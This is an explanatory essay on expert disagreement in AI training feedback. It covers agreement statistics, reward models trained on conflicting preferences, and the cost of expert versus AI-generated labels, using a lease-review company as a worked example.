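A lawyer who skips an amendment to a contract may prefer a well-written review that gets the notice period wrong. Her preference is a mistake, because she would change her mind if someone showed her the amendment. More time, better tools or a second lawyer would make such mistakes rarer.

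Two careful lawyers can read the same instruction differently because one pictures a first-time tenant as the client and the other pictures a retail chain. The remedy is to specify the intended reader in the instruction. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team read abstracts and judged whether 90 items were "substantially resolved". The non-expert's answers stood out from the rest. The researchers attributed this partly to the written guide, which didn't specify how sceptical a reader should be.

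Two lawyers can also know the reader, check every page and still disagree. Suppose the lease has no cap on the service charge, which is the tenant's share of the building's running costs. One lawyer would tell a small business to walk away. The other thinks most local landlords insist on this term and would tell the business to budget for the charge. Explaining the task further won't resolve the disagreement, so the company has to decide what advice its agent should give.

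Psychiatrists differed in this way in a study by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three certified psychiatrists used the same calibrated rubric to score 360 AI answers to invented mental health messages. The researchers measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when scores vary because the answers differ and close to 0 when they vary because the raters do. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight factors they scored, below a common minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where consistency matters most. In interviews, they described coherent but incompatible approaches that prioritized safety, keeping the person engaged, or the person's culture.

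Three people are too few to show how common such differences are, and this measure also falls when all the answers are about equally good. Some of the disagreement may also have been about how the product should behave. Jafari and colleagues suggest the psychiatrists had different views on how directive a chatbot should be, a question a developer could have settled in the instructions.

A developer can often find out why experts disagree by asking them to discuss it. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled examples separately, then discussed their disagreements and settled nearly all of them. About 69 per cent of the changes went in the same direction, which suggests that one expert had often overlooked a contradiction that the other had found. The few remaining disagreements may have been real differences of judgement. The lease company should get each lawyer's reasons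 in writing before the lawyers talk, because a junior lawyer may give way to a senior one.

### Correcting for luck

Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what luck would produce. Suppose two lawyers sort 100 clauses into "fine" and "risky":

| | Lawyer B: fine | Lawyer B: risky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A: fine | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Lawyer A: risky | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

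They agree on 72 + 12 = 84 clauses. Each calls 80 per cent of the clauses fine, so luck alone would produce agreement on 68 per cent, as in the earlier example. Kappa is then:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

The lawyers have achieved half of the possible improvement over luck.

The same agreement rate can produce quite different kappas. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people sorted 25 AI answers into "corrected" and "not corrected" and agreed 84 per cent of the time. They used the two labels about equally often, so chance agreement was only 50 per cent and kappa was 0.68. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four AI judges checked whether legal answers were faithful to their source documents and agreed 84.3 per cent of the time. But 86 per cent of the answers had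 the same label, which implies a kappa below 0.4. A developer should look at both the agreement rate and kappa, because a low kappa may only mean that one label is much more common than the other.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people who label the same items. Krippendorff's alpha also works for larger groups, for items that some people skipped, and for ordered scales, where a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The lease company would use it if five lawyers each scored a different selection of reviews from 1 to 5. A negative alpha, such as the −0.203 that Jafari's psychiatrists had on one factor, means that people disagree more than they would by chance.

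Agreement statistics don't show why people disagree. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), eight annotators with brief instructions compared predicted research with real papers. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was only 0.144 on the 30 pairs that more than one person had labelled. The researchers say that different interpretations of the task may be part of the reason, but careless labelling could produce the same number.

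### What more lawyers can and cannot fix

Suppose each lawyer picks the better of two reviews with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Two lawyers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Two fairly good lawyers can have an unimpressive agreement rate. If each is independently right on 75 per cent of pairs, both are right on 56.25 per cent and both are wrong on 6.25 per cent, so they agree on 62.5 per cent.

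The company can improve on this by taking the majority choice of three lawyers. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.422 + 0.422 = 84.4 per cent

In practice the gain will be smaller, because some leases are confusing and several lawyers will make the same mistake.

Now suppose that all three misread the instruction in the same way and so choose the wrong review on a fifth of the pairs. The majority is still right on 84.4 per cent of the others, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 84.4 = 67.5 per cent. Nine lawyers would raise this to about 76 per cent, but no number of lawyers could raise it above 80 per cent.

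The lawyers agree on every pair that they all misread, so their agreement rate rises from 62.5 to 70 per cent while the majority's accuracy falls by 17 points. The higher agreement rate would make the results look better than they are. Such shared errors are the main statistical risk of brief instructions, because lawyers who are told less rely more on assumptions that they may all share, such as that a review with more warnings is better. To find these errors, the company needs a check from outside the group, such as asking a few small business owners which review they could act on.

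### How often professionals agree

GDPval provides some of the best evidence on agreement between experts. Its professional graders agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time, and they spent over an hour on each comparison on average. Patwardhan and colleagues counted half an agreement when one grader called a tie and the other picked a winner. If every comparison had a right answer and mistakes were independent, experts who were each right about 82 per cent of the time would agree this often. But the graders also considered style and format, so some of the disagreement probably came from differences in taste.

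The researchers also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 65.7 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent agreement between experts. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so the grader's margin over guessing was roughly three quarters of the experts'. It did worse on work by OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because AI models tend to rate their own output more highly. A newer model would probably make a better grader.

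Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa or alpha, two measures of agreement that correct for chance. They considered these less suitable for scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, but alpha can handle ordered scores, so they could have used it.

Experts agreed most about the weakest models, because their work was easy to tell from a professional's. Disagreement is therefore likely to increase as an agent improves. A single expert's verdict is also unreliable when two pieces of work are close in quality. When other experts re-examined work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, they preferred GPT-5's version in 23 per cent of their ratings.

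### What disagreement does to training

If three lawyers split two to one, a developer will usually record only the majority's choice. The reward model then gets the same label as if all three had agreed.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two public datasets in which several annotators had compared or scored the same chatbot answers. The annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39 per cent of pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and traced most of the disagreement to things like length, format and ambiguous requests. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14 per cent of the disputed pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other.

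Reward models scored disputed pairs of answers much like agreed ones. One model, trained to predict scores from 1 to 5, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed, and 1.34 points apart when some annotators strongly preferred one answer and some strongly preferred the other. The size of the gap identified disputed pairs no better than guessing. Training on every annotator's verdict instead of the majority's didn't solve this. It made the models less confident in general, but not noticeably less confident about the disputed pairs.

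An AI judge had the same fault. It named a winner about as often when experts disagreed (74 per cent of pairs) as when they agreed (73 per cent). It also had consistent biases. When a request was ambiguous and a model asked for clarification, the judge marked that model down in five of six cases. An agent trained on such a judge's feedback might learn to guess what a client wants instead of asking.

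Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, removed much of the conflict between judgements before training. They collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets and had AI models label some of them by how objective and how controversial they were. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, later joined by some of the authors, checked part of the data. They started with the objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded any they couldn't decide. The researchers then used AI models and reward models to filter the rest, which left 26 million comparisons.

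A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on these pairs, averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8. Human checking helped most when annotators had good information. In a smaller test, it raised the average score by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also had a guideline and other notes for each pair, and by 3.2 points under the full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants. This suggests that many of the conflicts in the data were mistakes that people could correct with better information.

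These results don't show that the new models can recognise a real difference of opinion. The models use the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, and Liu and colleagues observe that benchmark pairs tend to have a clear winner. The same model scored 81.2 on a set of questions with several correct answers, while an older model that applies written criteria scored 90.6. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may lose minority preferences.

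*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the conflicting judgements and changed the reward model. The new model has four scoring components and another that sets how much weight each gets for a given trajectory. It was trained on crowdworkers' comparisons of simulated robots. Across six walking and running tasks, robots trained with it scored 84.3 on average, compared with 77.4 for robots trained with a similar model that had one scoring component.

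With the same number of comparisons, PrefMoE's advantage was negligible with 10 annotators and large with 100, so a company with a handful of lawyers might gain little. On two simple tasks, opening a door and closing a window, its four components did no better than one, probably because people judged these tasks similarly. PrefMoE also still gives each trajectory a single score, so it can't represent two lawyers who want opposite things from the same review.

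### Finding mistakes and unclear instructions

Most projects handle disagreement more simply. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or checking. Most of those that had to settle on one label used a majority vote, and only three datasets used statistical methods that can give more weight to reliable annotators. These methods reduce the effect of a careless lawyer, but they may also discount the one lawyer who read the instruction correctly if everyone else misread it.

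Gold items check for mistakes more directly. These are items with a settled right answer that the developer mixes into the ordinary work. The lease company could use pairs in which one review gets the notice period wrong. It would need a fair number of them, because a lawyer who is right three times in four still has a 9 per cent chance of getting at least 18 out of 20. The company should also avoid gold items that depend on taste. If it decided that the shorter review was always right, it would penalise lawyers for giving the opinions it hired them for.

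Calibration rounds are better for finding unclear instructions. Everyone judges the same small batch and compares answers, and the developer fixes the instruction before the main work starts. *Thomson* (2026) recommends checking the draft instruction against a list of common gaps first, so that experts don't spend expensive hours finding them. It also recommends filling the batch with difficult and varied cases. The company would learn very little from ten routine leases, but a lease with a missing schedule or two conflicting amendments might show that its lawyers make different assumptions.

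Calibrated experts can agree very closely when the question is mostly factual. For *ADRA-Bank* (2025), a benchmark for AI research agents, experts practised on a shared set of papers and reviewed each other's summaries. Two experts then annotated each item independently and agreed 96 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. A senior colleague settled the remaining differences. The study had no uncalibrated group for comparison, so it is unclear how much the practice helped.

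The lease company can't afford two lawyers for every pair, but it could send a random sample to a second lawyer who doesn't see the first one's choice. An AI model would be a cheaper second reviewer, though it may miss finer distinctions. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* first used an AI model as one of its two annotators. The model agreed well with the human annotator on the main question but used only three of the five labels, so a person replaced it.

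To adjudicate, a senior lawyer reads both sets of reasons and decides each disputed pair. If this lawyer also records the cause of each dispute, the company learns what to fix. Suppose that 22 of 40 disputes were mistakes, 12 came from different readings of the instruction, and 6 were differences of judgement. The company should first help the lawyers find amendments, then rewrite a sentence or two of the instruction. These counts would be approximate, since people can disagree about causes too. When three of Zhang's researchers classified the causes of disagreement in their own data, their chance-corrected agreement was only about 0.6.

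### Keeping the disagreement

When lawyers really disagree, the company can keep all their votes by replacing the 1 and 0 in the loss formula for comparisons with the share of lawyers who chose each review. If two of three chose A, the loss is lowest when the reward model predicts a 67 per cent chance of A, so training no longer pushes the scores as far apart as possible. But Zhang's results for training on every verdict suggest that this may not teach the model to recognise disputes about new reviews.

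Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, added a margin to the formula to make the preferred answer win by more when the vote is one-sided:

margin = |votes for A − n/2| / (n/2)

The margin is the difference between the two options' vote counts, divided by the total number of votes. With ten votes, it is 1 for a unanimous choice, 0.6 for an 8–2 split and 0 for a tie. On 150 test pairs, three annotators estimated how ten people would split their votes. Using the margin in training raised the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates from 0.57 to 0.63 for questions with several right answers, but left it at 0.80 for questions with one right answer. The votes used in training came from an AI model, so the study doesn't show how well this would work with experts' votes.

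Zhang and colleagues had the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range means people are likely to disagree. On one dataset, this raised the model's ability to pick out disputed pairs from 0.46 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its accuracy at predicting preferences stayed the same. A score of 0.62 is too low for automatic decisions, but the lease company could use the ranges to choose which reviews to show to more than one lawyer.

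A developer could also model each expert separately. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, using two large datasets of ordinary people's preferences between AI answers. Their reward model had one part shared by all users and a personal part for each. On one dataset, where users typically made about 225 comparisons each, removing the personal parts made no measurable difference to accuracy. Fitting a personal part for a new user from only five comparisons made predictions slightly worse.

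The method recovered strong differences that the researchers had put in artificial data, but it could have missed weaker ones in the real data. Two property lawyers with opposite views on how long a review should be might also be easier to tell apart than two members of the public. Still, the company would find such a difference more easily by counting how often each lawyer prefers the longer review, or by asking them.

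### One standard or several

A developer that enforces agreement may end up teaching the agent its own opinions. For example, if the lease company drops every lawyer who fails its gold items and rewrites the instruction until nobody disagrees, the remaining lawyers will repeat what the company already believed. Jafari and colleagues recommend that developers preserve experts' disagreements and learn from them, because averaging can hide several coherent approaches by combining them in a way no expert would.

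But the agent has to send each client one review, and conflicting examples may teach it the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues found in early experiments, which they did not pursue, that reward models trained on opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant features, such as text format. Refusing to set a standard also favors some experts over others. A majority vote imposes the majority's view, and training on every verdict gives the most influence to whoever works the most hours.

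The company should therefore insist on agreement about facts and about its own product decisions, such as who the reader is. It doesn't need to force agreement when the right advice depends on the client. The lawyers who disagree about length could both be right if the agent asked each client whether they wanted a full explanation or a summary.

The disagreement over the uncapped service charge is harder to resolve, because the agent can't tell the same client both to walk away and to sign. A compromise might be a vague warning that neither lawyer would send. The company would do better to have a senior lawyer choose one approach, write down the reasons and keep the other lawyers' verdicts. If clients later turn down good offices because of the agent's warnings, the company will already have examples of the other approach to train on.

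## What expert feedback costs

Most ways to handle disagreement, such as getting a second opinion or having a senior lawyer settle disputes, require more hours from expensive experts. The lease company has to choose between paying for those hours, writing a longer guide and letting AI models do some of the judging.

### A simple cost model

The cost of one usable item of feedback, such as a judged pair of reviews, is roughly:

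cost per usable item = (raters × hourly rate × hours each) / share accepted + (guidance + training) / usable items

The share accepted is the fraction of the work the company keeps after checking it. The company pays for rejected work too, so a low share raises the cost of each piece it keeps. Guidance is the cost of writing the instructions, and training is the cost of the time people spend learning them.

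The figures in this example are invented. Two lawyers at $100 an hour each spend half an hour judging a pair of reviews and writing down their reasons, which costs $100. If the company accepts 80 per cent of the results, each accepted result costs $125. Suppose a fuller guide would raise the share to 90 per cent, cutting that cost to $111. The guide costs $4,000 to write, and ten lawyers spend two hours each reading it, which costs another $2,000. At a saving of just under $14 per accepted result, the company recovers the $6,000 after about 432 accepted results.

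That number depends heavily on how much the guide improves the work:

| Share accepted with the guide | Cost per usable item, without the guide's own cost | Items needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (no improvement) | $125 | Never |
| 85% | $118 | 816 |
| 90% | $111 | 432 |
| 95% | $105 | 304 |

The first row describes a real possibility. When Rädsch and colleagues gave people longer text about surgical images without adding pictures, severe errors did not measurably fall.

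If lawyers also write the guide, their pay doesn't affect the break-even point. The guide takes them 60 hours to write and saves about eight minutes of their time per usable item, so the company breaks even at 432 items. Sending only one pair in ten to a second lawyer would save four times as much per usable item as the guide does. Each usable item would then cost about $69 without a guide, but the company would see far fewer of the lawyers' disagreements.

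The formula also makes a company look efficient if it doesn't check the work. Such a company accepts every item, so each appears to cost $100 even if a fifth of them are wrong.

### Hours and rates

Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) report experts' time in unusual detail in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*. They built an AI system that writes tests for AI agents, and wanted to know whether its tests were better than a rival system's. Three engineers, each with at least three years' experience, trained for two hours and then compared the same 40 pairs of tests, taking an average of 68 minutes a pair.

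The engineers' work comes to about 142 hours, only six of them for training. They spent nearly all the rest reading, because each comparison involved an agent's code, records of its behaviour, two plans and two programs. Shorter instructions would have saved almost no time. The paper doesn't report the engineers' pay, but at $100 an hour the work would have cost about $14,200, or $355 a pair.

The engineers disagreed about the overall winner in only eight of the 40 cases, so calling in the third engineer only when the first two disagreed would have saved at least 36 hours, a quarter of the total. Other kinds of feedback are much quicker. StepFun's annotators typically corrected an agent session in 31 minutes, and people marking passages in chatbot answers took less than eight minutes per pair of answers.

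Hourly rates vary even more than hours. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rates that platforms advertised in the four weeks to 4 December 2026. The last column uses the lease example's assumptions of two raters spending half an hour each and 80 per cent acceptance.

| Field | Lowest platform median, per hour | Highest platform median, per hour | Cost per usable item |
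|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 | $46–225 |
| Law | $20 | $141 | $25–176 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 | $23–225 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 | $38–138 |

These are a job board's figures for advertised rates, and contractors may earn less. The platforms also hire in different countries, which explains part of the gap. The $20 rate may be for simpler work or for lawyers who know a different country's leases, so a company that saw only the lowest rates could underestimate what the legal judgement it needs costs.

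A developer that hires through a vendor pays more than the contractor receives. Mercor passes about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to a report by The Information summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). At that ratio, a lawyer who earns $100 an hour costs the developer about $150, and the cost of the lease company's item rises from $125 to about $188.

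Some developers pay by the item instead. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (硅星人, 2026) quotes industry insiders on prices in China. A record of a user's actions in an app can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440), and a complete record of a piece of work for about 10,000 yuan ($1,500). These are asking prices from unnamed people, so they are a rough guide at best.

### What developers spend in total

According to the document that 茄子 describes, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it (roughly $560 million) from companies that develop AI models. In June, revenue was running at $2 billion a year. If contractors received two thirds of that, they would get about $3.7 million a day, close to the $4 million a day that the New York Times reported for August. The similarity makes both figures more credible, although Mercor may be the original source of each.

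Estimates for individual developers are weaker. *Data Annotator Recruiting for AI Labs*, a guide from a recruitment company, puts each major lab's spending on human-made training data at roughly $1 billion a year. It attributes the figure to TIME, as cited by micro1, a vendor that benefits if people believe the market is large. The estimate covers all human data, not only experts' work, and it is plausible but isn't a measurement. At June's rate, Mercor's model-developing customers were together paying it about $1.8 billion a year, so several labs could each be spending $1 billion if they also bought heavily from Mercor's rivals.

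### When short instructions save money

Short instructions are cheapest when a project is small or likely to change. Using the invented figures, a company that needed only 100 usable items would lose about $4,600 by writing the guide. According to 科技迷M, Katya's first project paused after two days, so a manual that took two hours to read would have used up an eighth of her working time on it.

Turnover makes a guide more expensive too. If the lease company had to replace all ten of its lawyers, the new lawyers' reading time would cost another $2,000, and the guide would need 144 more items to pay for itself.

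On a longer project, answering the experts' questions uses up some of the money saved on guidance. Suppose each of the ten lawyers asks the same six questions, and each answer takes 15 minutes of the lawyer's time and 15 of an engineer's. That adds up to 30 hours. If the engineer costs as much as the lawyer, the total is $3,000, half the price of the guide. Sending each answer to all ten lawyers would avoid most of this cost.

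Rejected work can cost far more. The *BeaverTails* team rejected every batch for two weeks. Vendors and contractors may bear some of the loss. 硅星人 reports that Chinese AI developers have begun testing whether the data they buy improves their models, and that they blacklist suppliers whose data is a mess.

The cost also reappears in review. If a senior lawyer at $150 an hour spends ten minutes checking each item, each usable item costs about $31 more, which is more than twice what the guide saves. A company that reviews everything because it doesn't trust its instructions would do better to improve the instructions and review a sample.

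Improving a labeling guide need not take weeks. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied a project in which two experienced mathematics teachers with doctorates sorted tutors' remarks into 30 categories. The teachers met weekly for six months to label remarks, discuss disagreements and revise their guide. The researchers then tried quicker ways to improve the earliest version of the guide.

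Six AI models labelled 6,595 remarks using the early guide, and the researchers looked for the remarks on which the models disagreed most. The teachers gave feedback on these disagreements in three ways, and another model used their feedback to rewrite the guide. The researchers tested each version by having the six models apply it to 4,032 remarks that the teachers had already labelled.

| How the guide was revised | Time per teacher | Accuracy of the AI labels |
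|---|---|---|
| Not revised | None | 53.4% |
| AI model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Teachers edited the model's revisions | 0.9 hours | 53.7% |
| Teachers answered the model's questions | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
| Teachers labelled 60 disputed remarks each and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Teachers' own weekly revisions | Six months | 57.8% |

Having experts edit a model's guesses about how they would settle a dispute took the least time but was almost useless. The model had no information about how the experts would decide, and their edits seem to leave most of the problem in place. Having experts decide real cases and give their reasons worked much better.

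The 2.8 hours are slightly misleading because these teachers had already spent months arguing about the categories. Experts new to the task might need longer or give less consistent reasons. AI models did all the labelling, so the results don't show which guide people would follow best.

The lease company could still copy the method by giving several AI models the short instruction, finding the pairs of reviews the models disagree on, and having two lawyers each judge 60 of those pairs and give reasons. If the lawyers took as long as the teachers did, this would cost about $560 instead of the $4,000 for writing a guide. If the reading time and the improvement in the work stayed the same, the company would break even after about 185 items instead of 432.

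### The price of AI feedback

AI models can also provide the feedback. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost and quality of human and AI labels for detecting hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. Six crowdworkers, paid £9 an hour, labelled 5,000 comments. The researchers used 3,800 of these for training, at a stated cost of $316, and kept the rest for testing. GPT-5.2 labelled almost 26,000 comments for $28.

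The researchers then trained four small language models to detect hostile comments. Three did better with the large set of AI labels than with the human labels. The biggest improvement was from 0.726 to 0.771, where 1 is a perfect score, while the fourth model's score fell from 0.740 to 0.718. With 3,800 AI labels, which cost about $4, one model did clearly better than with human labels and the other three did about as well.

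Using AI labels saves less than it first appears. Hakimi and colleagues divided the cost of the human work evenly among the comments, but each training comment had one human label and each test comment had three to six. Dividing the cost by the number of labels instead puts the human training labels at about $194, which is seven times the price of the AI labels rather than eleven. The human labels for the test comments cost the other $222, and a developer that trains on AI labels still needs them to check the AI labels. The whole project would therefore have cost about $250 with AI training labels and $416 with human ones.

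The AI labels also depended on a well-designed question. GPT-5.2 called 30 per cent of the comments hostile when asked for a single verdict. When the researchers asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed the group negatively, the figure was 22 per cent, the same as in the human test set. They had originally split the question in two because crowdworkers couldn't agree on the single version.

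This experiment is a poor guide to the price of replacing a lawyer. The crowdworkers had no professional expertise and spent about 11 seconds on each yes-or-no judgement of a short comment. The study also leaves out the cost of writing the guidelines, which was the same for people and models, and its AI prices date from late 2025.

Medical scans are closer to expert work. In *Taurus*, Hu and Sharma (2026) had AI models outline the aorta, the body's main artery, and related structures in CT scans. The best version of their system cost $1.22 a scan, about 1 per cent of the lease company's $125 item. But when they trained other models on labels from the first version, those models scored 0.699 and 0.522 on two datasets, compared with 0.975 and 0.804 for models trained on human labels. Later versions drew much better outlines, but nobody had tested those outlines as training data. *The Differential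 Reasoning Router* (2026) cites a comparison across several labelling tasks in which models trained on AI labels consistently did worse than those trained on human labels.

Cheap AI labels can therefore be good enough to train on, but a developer can't infer this from the labels' price or from how sensible they look. The lease company could test an AI judge the way it would test a manual, by training one agent on the judge's choices and another on the lawyers'.

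### Models for routine items, experts for hard ones

Developers can combine model and expert feedback by having a model judge every item and sending experts the ones it is unsure about. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets two thresholds on a model's uncertainty. A fast model handles items below the lower threshold, a slower reasoning model handles those in between, and a human expert handles the rest. The method uses a sample of items with known answers to choose the cheapest thresholds that should keep errors below a chosen limit.

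With the limit at 5 per cent, this method cost between 46 and 86 per cent less than using experts for every question, across five sets of questions on mathematics, logic, programming and general knowledge. No experts took part, however. The researchers used the official answers instead, so the "expert" was never wrong, and they set an artificial price for each answer. They also left out the cost of the expert answers needed to set the thresholds. *HyPAC* shows that the method works when there is a right answer and the expert knows it, which isn't the case when two lawyers disagree about an uncapped service charge.

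Other evidence suggests a smaller saving. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites research on software engineering in which models could replace 9 to 33 per cent of people's labelling work without significantly changing agreement, provided that the model's confidence was used to choose which items people saw.

In *CrowdAgent* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), AI models labelled posts about disasters, and workers from a crowdsourcing platform labelled the hardest ones in three batches, each containing 5 per cent of the data. Accuracy rose from 76.9 per cent after the first AI round to 89.4 per cent at the end. The whole process cost about $12.40, and the three human batches accounted for roughly two thirds of both the cost and the improvement.

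Each batch raised overall accuracy by nearly three percentage points. If the workers' answers were all correct, the models must have been wrong on more than half of the posts in each batch, compared with about a fifth of all posts before the first batch. The system was therefore good at choosing posts that were worth paying people to check. It used GPT-4o mini, an old model, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes for workers to correct.

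This approach fails when a model is confidently wrong. In Hu and Sharma's experiments, the AI reviewer could mark a scan as needing a human. It identified the worst failures on two of the six datasets but did little better than guessing on the other four, so a doctor who checked only the marked scans would have missed most of the subtle errors. Hakimi and colleagues found a related problem in the small models they trained. Models trained on human labels made 2 to 14 per cent of their errors with more than 90 per cent confidence, compared with 11 to 30 per cent for models trained on GPT-5.2's labels.

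Disagreement between models may be a better signal than one model's confidence, and He and colleagues used it to choose their disputed remarks. But models can make the same mistake. Hakimi and colleagues found that every AI labelling method they tried marked far more comments about border control as hostile than people did. A lease company that relied on disagreement would never send its lawyers the pairs where every model preferred the same bad review.

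Showing the expert the model's answer may not save time either. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites a study in which people who saw an AI model's label felt more confident but worked no faster, and tended to defer to the model. This is another reason for the lawyers to give their own view first.

With invented figures again, suppose the lease company has 1,000 pairs to judge. Lawyers would charge $125,000 at $125 a pair. If an AI judge read every pair for $1 a pair and passed 200 hard ones to the lawyers, who also checked 50 of the routine ones, the total would be $32,250. That is probably too low, because hard pairs take longer than average. If the hard pairs took twice as long, the total would be $57,250, less than half of what the lawyers would charge to judge every pair.

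Dropping the 50 routine checks would save the company another $6,250 but remove its only protection against the AI judge's confident mistakes. Because 50 is already a small sample, the judge could still be wrong on up to about 6 per cent of the routine pairs even if the lawyers found no errors.
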